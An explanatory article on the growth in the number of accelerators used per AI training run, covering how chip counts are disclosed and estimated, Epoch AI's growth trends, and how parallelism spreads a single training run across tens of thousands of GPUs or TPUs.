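# Growth in the number of accelerators used per AI training run

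## What does the accelerator count of a training run measure, and how is it known?

The accelerator count of an AI training run is the number of specialised chips that work together to train one model. In the early 2010s, researchers trained leading models on a handful of graphics chips. By 2026, the largest disclosed runs used more than 100,000 accelerators. Published counts come from company statements, technical papers, and databases such as *Data on AI Models*, which is kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

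An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from Nvidia. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, a large set of numbers, step by step to improve the network's outputs. A single chip cannot hold a very large model or finish the arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips.

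A training run is one continuous effort to train one model, from the start of a stage to its end, and a modern language model usually goes through more than one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a "token") across trillions of them. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and to strengthen particular skills. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can use different numbers of chips, so a chip count given for a model is incomplete without the stage.

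### From chips to compute

The count matters mainly because of what it buys, which is arithmetic. Researchers measure that in FLOP, single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, and they call the total for a run its training compute. One identity ties the two together:

training compute = accelerator count × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Peak FLOP/s is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run uses for useful model arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips, and Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

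The identity counts only useful arithmetic, meaning the arithmetic the model itself requires. Google trained its language model PaLM on 6,144 TPU chips. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, those chips ran at 46.2% of peak by this measure, but at 57.8% if all the arithmetic they did is included. Some of the difference was repeated work, since the chips discarded intermediate results to save memory and then computed them again. Using the higher figure in the identity would overstate PaLM's training compute by a quarter.

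Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published nearly every term. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, at 38–43% utilisation. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) in BF16, the 16-bit number format behind Meta's utilisation figures. At 40% utilisation the whole group of chips delivers:

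16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second

Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by that rate gives about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

The compute figure is calculated from the model's size and the amount of training data, not from the chip count, so the calculation is not circular. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

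Meta also published the chip time. Running 16,384 chips for 68 days would take 26.7 million GPU-hours, but Meta's model card, as copied on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million for the 405B model. That is about 16% more, which is good agreement for a calculation with four inputs. The listed hours would occupy all 16,384 chips for 78 days, and average utilisation over those hours comes to about 35%, below the range Meta measured during training. Hardware failures and restarts probably explain part of the gap, and the listed total may also include post-training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 figure leaves out.

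However, calculating the number of chips from a total in GPU-hours also requires the run's duration, which developers often do not disclose. The same 30.84 million GPU-hours could come from 8,192 chips running for 157 days.

### What Epoch AI's database records

Epoch AI's database has a field for each term of the identity. Its field guide defines "hardware quantity" as the number of chips used in training, and separate fields record the chip type, the training time in hours and the utilisation. Training time is the elapsed time across all phases of a model's development, including post-training, so multiplying it by a chip count that applied only to pretraining carries a small risk of error.

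Epoch AI's staff find models through literature reviews, conference proceedings, news, press releases and suggestions from the public, and they use a weekly automated web search to find new releases. A model counts as "notable" if it has a state-of-the-art result, more than 1,000 citations, wide use, historical importance or a large training cost. Where a developer has published details, Epoch AI copies them. Otherwise its researchers estimate what they can and explain their reasoning in a notes field.

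The hardware fields are mostly empty. Of 3,731 models in the full database, notable or not, the field guide shows these entries:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation (model arithmetic only) | 63 | 2% |

These shares describe the whole database, and for recent frontier models one has to piece the information together. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, note that Epoch AI lists even the type of training chip for only 38% of the closed models among its notable ones. Disclosure is not much better for openly downloadable models. The same researchers searched the documentation of the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and for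 more than 40% they found no sign of which chips the developers had used.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it used details of the training hardware to estimate compute for only five of them: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2, Grok-2 and Grok-3. Llama 3.1 is not among the five, although Meta disclosed its chips, because Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. For several of the best-known models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A chip count derived from such an estimate would include that error as well as any uncertainty about training duration and utilisation.

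Epoch AI labels each record in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" to show how uncertain the figures for training compute, parameters and dataset size are. The labels stand for 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction. The chip count has no such label, so a reader has to open the notes to tell whether it came from a technical paper or a second-hand report. Epoch AI also uses the chip count to calculate each run's power draw, multiplying it by the power per chip and two overhead factors. An error in the chip count would therefore cause a proportional error in the power estimate, which is about 23 megawatts for Llama 3.1.

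### Installed chips and working chips

The number of chips at a site is its installed capacity, which can be a good deal larger than the number used in a training run. Using it as a substitute when a developer discloses nothing about the run can therefore overstate the accelerator count. For example, Meta's cluster held 24,576 GPUs in eight groups of 3,072, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that pretraining used at most 16,384 of them, or two thirds.

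In a June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the commentator Lisan al Gaib assumed that OpenAI had trained the model on all of roughly 112,000 installed GPUs. The assumption had some basis, since NVIDIA had said that it and OpenAI brought up a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which then completed "multiple large-scale training runs". But a cluster can complete several runs without any single run using all of its GPUs. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the newer GPT-6 Astra was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

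If Brockman's statement is right, the figure for GPT-5.5 was too high, but it is harder to say by how much. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, the Yicai journalist 吕 (2026) reported a narrower statement by Aidan Clark, OpenAI's research vice-president, that Astra was the first model OpenAI had *pretrained* on more than 100,000 GPUs. Clark's statement would still allow GPT-5.5 to have used more than 100,000 during reinforcement learning. Brockman's rules this out, but it gives only an upper limit. OpenAI may have used 95,000 chips, which would make the estimate nearly right, or a third as many. Since training compute is proportional to the number of chips, an estimate of GPT-5.5's compute based on 112,000 chips would be too high by the same factor.

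Companies have good reasons to leave a site's chips out of their largest run, because they also need chips for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could finish more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and noted that larger sites let laboratories run more experiments as well as bigger final runs. A company's spending on compute can also rise while its final training runs get smaller. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

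### Unequal chips and ambiguous units

Even a correct count is little help in estimating compute unless the type of chip is also known. The table compares four generations of Nvidia hardware at 16-bit precision. The third column converts each chip to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak FLOP/s, and the last column gives the number of chips needed to match the combined peak of Llama 3.1's 16,384 H100s.

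| Chip | Peak teraFLOP/s (16-bit) | H100-equivalents | Chips to match 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.13 | about 130,000 |
| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | about 52,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 16,384 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | about 2,500 | about 2.5 | about 6,500 |

A run on 20,000 A100s would therefore have a larger count than Meta's but well under half the peak arithmetic. Converting to H100-equivalents removes that distortion, but the result depends on number format. By NVIDIA's figures, the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, so a conversion is valid only if it uses the same precision for both chips. The unit also ignores memory and networking, which affect how much of the peak a run can reach.

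With the newest hardware, the count depends on which unit is counted. Nvidia's GB200 module combines two Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor, and each GPU is a package of two silicon dies. Nvidia sells the modules in racks called NVL72, each of which can correctly be counted as 36 modules, 72 GPUs or 144 dies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+" of the company's Grace Blackwell NVLink72. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* has the right unit in its headline, but its text refers to server racks. A hundred thousand such racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

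TPU counts have long caused similar confusion. Each second- and third-generation chip has two cores, and Google named the groups of chips it rented out by their number of cores, so a "v3-512" has 256 chips. A reader who mistakes the number in the name for a chip count will overestimate the compute by a factor of two.

The count can also change during a run. Meta's Llama team lists 8,192 GPUs for one stage of pretraining, 16,384 for the next, and 16,384 again for the stage that taught the model to handle long documents. The familiar figure of 16,384 is therefore the run's maximum, and the average was lower. When a company says only that it used "more than" some number of chips, readers usually can't tell whether it means the maximum or the average.

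### Why forecasters track the count separately

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. The number of chips is worth tracking separately because each of these factors has different limits. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a longer run delays the model's release. Chip speed depends on manufacturers, whose progress Epoch AI tracks in a separate database of more than 100 accelerators. The number of chips depends on money, electricity, factory output and the ability to keep a very large cluster working. Epoch AI's researchers think that larger clusters have probably contributed more than any other factor to the growth of frontier training compute since 2018, so a forecast that extends the compute trend depends largely on how many chips developers will use.

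Cost estimates also need the accelerator count separately, because a total in FLOP does not show what hardware a developer had to buy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) started from 276 models in Epoch AI's database and recorded the type and quantity of hardware, the training time and the utilisation rate.

The count also lets a forecaster check whether a proposed run is feasible. The identity implies that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about 26 times Llama 3.1's training compute, would need about 290,000 H100s or 116,000 GB200 GPUs if it lasted 100 days at 40% utilisation. Before GPT-6 appeared, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total. On H100s, the run would therefore have used more than half of the company's chips for over three months, while hundreds of millions of people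 were using ChatGPT.

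## How fast has the accelerator count grown?

The number of chips in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.69 a year since 2018, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every 16 months. This rate is a trend fitted to many models, and individual runs vary widely around it. Several of the best-known chip counts are for a data centre rather than a training run.

### The disclosed runs

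The table lists well-known runs in order of release, with the kind of source behind each count.

| Date | Model | Chip | Count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 | AlexNet | Nvidia GTX 580 | 2 | Developers' paper |
| Jun 2013 | Coates and colleagues' image network | Nvidia GTX 680 | 64 | Developers' paper |
| Nov 2016 | NASv3 (Google) | GPU | 800 | Developers' paper |
| Jun 2017 | Transformer (Google) | Nvidia P100 | 8 | Developers' paper |
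| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Nvidia V100 | no figure | – |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM (Google) | TPU v4 | 6,144 | Developers' paper |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Nvidia A100 | about 25,000 | Unconfirmed reports |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Nvidia H100 | up to 16,384 | Developers' paper |
| Aug 2024 | Grok 2 (xAI) | Nvidia H100 | about 15,000 | Press report |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | Developers' paper |
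| Feb 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | Nvidia H100 | 100,000 or 200,000 | Conflicting press reports |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | Nvidia H100 and H200 | at most about 200,000 | Company's figure for the whole cluster |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Nvidia Grace Blackwell | more than 100,000 | Executives' statements |

In 2012, AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom, was trained on two gaming GPUs. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues linked 64 GPUs to train a network with 11 billion parameters. Growth was uneven, though. In 2017, Google researchers trained the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

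NASv3's 800 GPUs look out of place between those two because they did a different kind of work. NASv3 was a search for good network designs in which each GPU trained its own small candidate network, whereas in a run like Llama 3.1's, every chip works on the same model. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, measured growth from NASv3 to Llama 3.1, so the "20x" compares two different kinds of work.

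OpenAI named the chip it used to train GPT-3 but did not say how many it used. The trade magazine R&D World estimates that the run took roughly 3 million GPU-hours, which is a month on 4,000 chips or under two weeks on 10,000. The GPT-4 figure is no more certain. DailyAI's *Elon Musk reveals xAI's "Colossus," probably the most powerful supercomputer* reports only that people believed the number was 25,000, and adds that it could be much higher. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is based partly on details of its hardware, so it is not an independent check on the chip count.

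Other leading developers have published less. Rahman notes that Google used more chips for Gemini 1.0 Ultra than Meta did for Llama 3.1, but Google did not report how many. Ríos and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed which hardware had trained which model. OpenAI has been a little more open about its recent models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas.

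### Colossus, Grok 3 and Grok 4

The count jumped from about 16,000 chips to 100,000 or more with Colossus, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI brought 100,000 H100s online there in September 2024, after 122 days of work, and that Musk planned to double the site to 200,000 GPUs within months. Grok 2, released a few weeks earlier, used around 15,000 H100s.

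xAI released Grok 3 the following February. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) credits the model to Colossus and to ten times the compute of earlier leading models. For the number of chips one has to rely on the press, and the press disagrees. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* ties pretraining to 100,000 H100s, apparently an inference from what the site held at the time. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 200,000.

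The lower figure fits the other evidence well. R&D World reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips, and Colossus had been running for about 24 weeks when xAI unveiled the model. Going from 15,000 to 100,000 H100s increases the chip count 6.7-fold, so a tenfold increase in compute would need a run only 1.5 times as long.

*Grok 3 Scales Up* describes the higher figure, 200,000, as double the number Meta used for Llama 4, which would make Meta's count 100,000. That comparison looks wrong, because Epoch AI estimates the compute of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 15 days. Both numbers are probably installed capacity. Alternatively, xAI may have pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 chips and used more for reinforcement learning, in which case each report would be right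 about one stage.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. xAI says that it ran the model's reinforcement learning on "Colossus, our 200,000 GPU cluster". Here xAI comes closer to disclosing how many chips it used, since it names the training stage and the cluster, but it does not say that one run occupied the whole cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total, which would take 200,000 chips 51 days or 100,000 chips 102 days. Either is plausible. The estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI scaled it up from Grok 3 using xAI's often vague statements.

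If xAI used the whole cluster, Grok 4 may hold the record for chip count, ahead of Astra. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4 as the largest known run by compute, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though that listing may predate Astra.

Later figures for Colossus are even less useful for counting the accelerators in a single training run. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* put the original site at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus about 30,000 GB200s in September 2025. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* quotes Musk as saying that more than 230,000 GPUs there were training Grok, which is the sum of everything installed. The programmer Simon Willison describes a deal that lets Anthropic use all of the site's capacity, so by 2026 the chips were not reserved for Grok.

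### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's figure for Astra is better evidence than any of the Colossus numbers because the company's executives were describing the training run itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said it took place at the Stargate site in Texas.

The number became public through a press briefing and interviews. The main text of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include it. Franzen's (2026) account of the briefing, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, gives the unit as "DBUs", almost certainly a mistake for GPUs.

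Astra's training compute is unknown because "more than 100,000" is only a lower bound on the number of chips and OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. If the chips were GB200s running at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would have passed Grok 4's estimated compute after 58 days.

### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI examined how much each factor contributed to the growth in training compute, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A list of famous runs would be a poor basis for a growth rate because people remember the extremes.

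For each ingredient, the researchers plotted the logarithm of its value against time and fitted a straight line. A straight line means growth by a constant factor each year, and the slope gives the factor. To test how much the result depended on which models were in the data, they repeated the fit on 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original list with some models repeated and others left out.

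| Annual growth factor | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator count | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Chip speed (peak FLOP/s) | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Product of the three | 3.58 | 4.27 | 4.93 |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 3.74 | 4.17 | 4.62 |

The accelerator count doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.69 = 1.32 years, or about 16 months. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the growth rate correspond to doubling times of about 21 and 13 months.

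Because the three ingredients multiply together, their growth factors can't simply be added up to find each one's share. Their logarithms can. The logarithms of the median factors are 0.525 for the count, 0.425 for training time and 0.344 for chip speed, and they sum to 1.294. The count's share is therefore:

0.525 / 1.294 ≈ 41%

Training time accounts for about 33% and chip speed for about 27%. Epoch AI did this calculation separately for each bootstrap sample and got a median of 40% for the accelerator count. The count is the largest single contributor, but longer runs and faster chips together have contributed more.

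Multiplying the three medians gives 3.65, well short of the 4.27 in the table. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Some models have a known chip count but no training time, or the reverse, so each line is fitted to a slightly different set of models, while the product uses only models with all three entries. The product's trend closely matches the direct trend in training compute, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the two.

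The table omits utilisation because only 22 of the models had an estimate of it. Among those models, utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for roughly 7% of compute growth (90% confidence interval 0% to 12%).

Epoch AI also tested other model selections and start years. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 made no statistically significant difference, although the count's share rose from 40% to 48% in the top 5. That might mean the very largest developers depend more on adding chips, but the sample is small. Starting in 2017 or 2019 changed little, except that chip speed grew 1.6 times a year with a 2017 start. Definitions of "frontier" also vary, with the Epoch AI field guide using the top five models and the database's main page using the top ten.

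These tests address only the choice of models, so they can't correct a wrong entry, such as a site's capacity recorded as a run's chip count, or add the runs that developers keep secret. If the secret runs are larger than the disclosed ones, and the gap has widened as companies became less open, the true growth rate is above 1.69.

Epoch AI also finds that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, while the power drawn by each GPU grows only a few percent a year. Together these trends imply a somewhat higher rate, with the accelerator count growing by a factor of about 1.9 a year, at the top of the range in the table. Epoch AI calculates power from the same chip counts, so this is not independent confirmation. The rates probably differ because the trends cover different models and years.

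### How endpoints change the rate

Growth rates calculated from only two runs vary far more than the bootstrap range. The table uses release dates and treats Astra's count as exactly 100,000, so the rates that end with Astra are minimums, setting aside the uncertainty in Grok 3's count.

| From | To | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2) | Astra (100,000) | 13.9 | 2.17 | 11 months |
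| NASv3 (800) | Llama 3.1 (16,384) | 7.7 | 1.48 | 21 months |
| NASv3 (800) | Astra (100,000) | 9.8 | 1.63 | 17 months |
| Llama 3.1 (16,384) | Astra (100,000) | 2.1 | 2.35 | 10 months |
| Grok 3 (100,000, reported) | Astra (100,000) | 1.5 | 1.00 | none |

The second row is Rahman's "20x" figure, which works out to growth of 1.46 times a year if 2016 to 2024 counts as a full eight years. That is noticeably slower than Epoch AI's trend. Moving the end point two years later, to Astra, raises the rate to 1.63, close to the trend. The starting point also matters, since growth would appear to have sped up sharply if measured from Llama 3.1 and to have stopped if measured from Grok 3.

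The trend would have given very different forecasts for September 2026 depending on the starting run. Growth of 1.69 times a year gives about 50,000 chips starting from Llama 3.1 and about 225,000 starting from Grok 3. Astra's disclosed minimum lies between them. xAI was far ahead of the trend in early 2025, and OpenAI's first run above 100,000 GPUs came a year and a half later, so the apparent standstill may mostly reflect how early xAI built Colossus.

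Computing power still grew while the number of chips stayed flat. If Astra ran on GB200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, its 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, and growth from Grok 3 is about 1.8 times a year in H100-equivalents. If Grok 3 really used 200,000 H100s, Astra's minimum chip count would be half of Grok 3's, and growth in H100-equivalents would be only about 1.2 times a year.

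### Record runs and typical models

All of these rates describe the largest runs. Most notable models are far smaller. The database lacks most chip counts, so training compute is the better measure of the gap. Epoch AI lists compute for 22 notable models released between January and September 2025. Their median is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4, the largest, used more than 120 times as much. At 40% utilisation, a developer could train the median model in two months on about 2,000 H100s.

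A run of that size can produce a very capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. R&D World gives the total as roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on that many chips. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, though Meta had used eight times as many chips and eleven times as many GPU-hours.

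Much of the saving came from the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute.

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.7 a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2), similar to the frontier rate. Epoch AI has not split that growth into number of chips, training time and chip speed, and release date explains only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. A typical model's chip count may therefore have grown at quite a different rate from the record chip count.

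## How can one model be trained on tens of thousands of chips?

Developers split the chips into groups, give each group different training examples, and divide the model among the chips within each group. The total number of chips is the number of groups multiplied by the number of chips in each. Dividing the examples and dividing the model both require the chips to exchange data constantly, and a fault in one chip can stop all the others.

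### Dividing the work

In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model and uses the model's prediction errors to calculate a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change and in which direction. It then adjusts the parameters and starts on the next batch.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one group had processed the whole batch.

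However, Llama 3.1's parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs room for gradients and intermediate results. Developers therefore split each copy across many chips, using some combination of four methods:

- Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer of the network. Every chip multiplies its own part, and the chips combine their results before the next operation.
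- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. The chip passes its output to the next one, as on an assembly line.
- Context parallelism splits a long document into segments and gives them to different chips.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Different chips hold different "experts", the sub-networks from which the model selects a few for each token, and the software sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

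Llama 3.1 is not a mixture-of-experts model, so Meta used only the first three, together with data parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the configuration for each stage of pretraining:

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Sequences per copy | Tokens per sequence | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 32 | 8,192 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 8,192 | 41% |
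| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 131,072 | 38% |

The four factors multiply to the total. For the middle row:

8 × 1 × 16 × 128 = 16,384

Each copy of the model was split across 128 GPUs, in 16 servers of eight. Each server held about eight of the model's 126 layers, and its eight GPUs shared the work of each layer. In each step, the 128 copies each processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, making a batch of about 16.8 million tokens. At the speed Meta reports, all 16,384 GPUs finished a step and synchronised roughly every six seconds.

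When Meta doubled the number of GPUs, it kept the batch the same size, so each copy had half as many sequences to process. That cost a little efficiency. In a pipeline, the later chips wait at the start of a step for the first outputs to reach them, and the earlier chips run out of work before the end. Meta's team gives the ratio of idle time to working time as:

(P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of chips in the pipeline, M is the number of pieces the software cuts each copy's share of the batch into, and V is the number of blocks of layers on each chip. With P = 16, M = 16 and V = 1, the chips would be idle for almost as long as they worked. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each chip several smaller blocks, but halving M still doubles the ratio of idle time to working time. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, which the team attributes to the smaller share of the batch per copy.

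### The critical batch size

Meta could have avoided that loss by doubling the batch along with the number of GPUs. But larger batches bring diminishing returns. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the change that would most improve the model on all its training text. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but once the estimate is fairly accurate, further examples hardly change it. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which this happens.

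Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple model of the trade-off in 2018. To reach a given level of performance with batch size B, a run needs:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps needed with an extremely large batch, E_min is the number of examples needed with a very small one, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Suppose that S_min is 100,000 and that a developer keeps quadrupling both the number of data-parallel copies and the batch:

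| Batch size | Steps needed | Speed-up from the last quadrupling | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of critical | 500,000 | – | 1.25 × E_min |
| Critical | 200,000 | 2.5 times | 2 × E_min |
| 4 × critical | 125,000 | 1.6 times | 5 × E_min |
| 16 × critical | 106,250 | 1.2 times | 17 × E_min |

The last quadrupling saves only 15% of the steps, and the run processes more than three times as much data.

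Estimates of the threshold for real models are rough. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2024:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, a little over twice the batch Meta used. At 16 sequences per copy of the model, that batch could be split across about 277 copies, or 35,000 GPUs. This is a long extrapolation, since the researchers who borrowed the formula applied it to runs of at most 152 billion tokens. The exponent matters more than the exact figure, because it means that the room for data-parallel chips grows more slowly than the dataset. Ten times as much training data raises the critical batch size only about threefold.

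*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, found that the threshold also rises during a run. When the institute's researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as the threshold rose, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to slightly better performance in 43% fewer steps. A developer can therefore use more data-parallel chips effectively late in a run than at the start.

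Past the threshold, a developer with chips to spare has to split each copy of the model more finely, which means more communication.

### Matching the work to the network

Some forms of parallelism need a faster network than others. In tensor parallelism, chips have to wait for each other's results within every layer, whereas in data parallelism they exchange gradients once per step and can do much of it while still computing. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside single servers, where the links are fastest, and ran data parallelism across the widest span of the network. GPUs could communicate at full speed within groups of 3,072, but Meta provided only a seventh of that capacity between groups.

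The gap between fast and slow links is large on newer machines too. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of 8,192 GB200 GPUs in which each GPU has 1,800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth within its rack and 100 between racks. Most of the traffic between racks overlapped with computation, so it added only about 20 milliseconds, or 1.6%, to a step of 1.27 seconds. For mixture-of-experts models, the cloud company CoreWeave tries to keep chips that exchange tokens in the same rack.

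MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, shows how well training scales as chips are added. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the increase in chips, so a system that is twice as fast with twice the chips scores 100%. For the November 2026 round, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97% efficiency on the DeepSeek-V3 test between 256 and 1,024 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs, with training time falling from 16 minutes to about four. Faster chips also shorten training. With 1,024 GPUs, Nvidia's previous generation took 8.03 minutes and the new one took 4.14 (NVIDIA, 2026).

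The largest entries in that round used 10,240 GPUs, but the 97% figure doesn't extend to them. CoreWeave's results from the June round give a better idea of what happens at larger scale, because the company ran the same test on three sizes of cluster:

| GPUs | Minutes | Efficiency relative to 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 69% |

CoreWeave describes this as strong scaling efficiency, but the largest cluster fell nearly a third short of the ideal speed-up. Real training runs probably lose less. The test uses a small, fixed amount of training, so each chip has less to do as the cluster grows, and fixed delays take up a larger share of a two-minute job than of a three-month one.

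Microsoft's test kept the work per GPU constant instead and measured 99.8% efficiency, but it compared only 7,168 GPUs with 8,192, an increase of 14%. Such a test also measures only the time per step. If the batch grows with the cluster past the critical size, the steps stay fast but each extra example contributes less.

### TPU pods and optical switches

Google joins its TPUs into pods with a dedicated chip-to-chip network. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, give the size of a pod in each generation built for training:

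| Year | Generation | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | TPU v2 | 256 |
| 2018 | TPU v3 | 1,024 |
| 2021 | TPU v4 | 4,096 |
| 2023 | TPU v5p | 8,960 |
| 2025 | Ironwood | 9,216 |

The number of chips per pod grew 36-fold in eight years, but almost all of that growth came before 2024. Ironwood pods have only 3% more chips than their predecessors, although each chip is about five times as fast at 16-bit precision.

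In the first two generations, Google wired the chips in a flat grid whose opposite edges connect, so each chip has four direct neighbours. Since TPU v4 the grid has been three-dimensional, with six neighbours per chip. It is built from cubes of 64 chips (4 × 4 × 4), each of which fills one rack. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links run from its faces to optical circuit switches.

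These switches contain tiny mirrors that redirect beams of light. Google can tilt the mirrors in milliseconds to change which cubes are neighbours, without moving any cables. The switches set up the physical connections, and the TPUs route individual messages over them.

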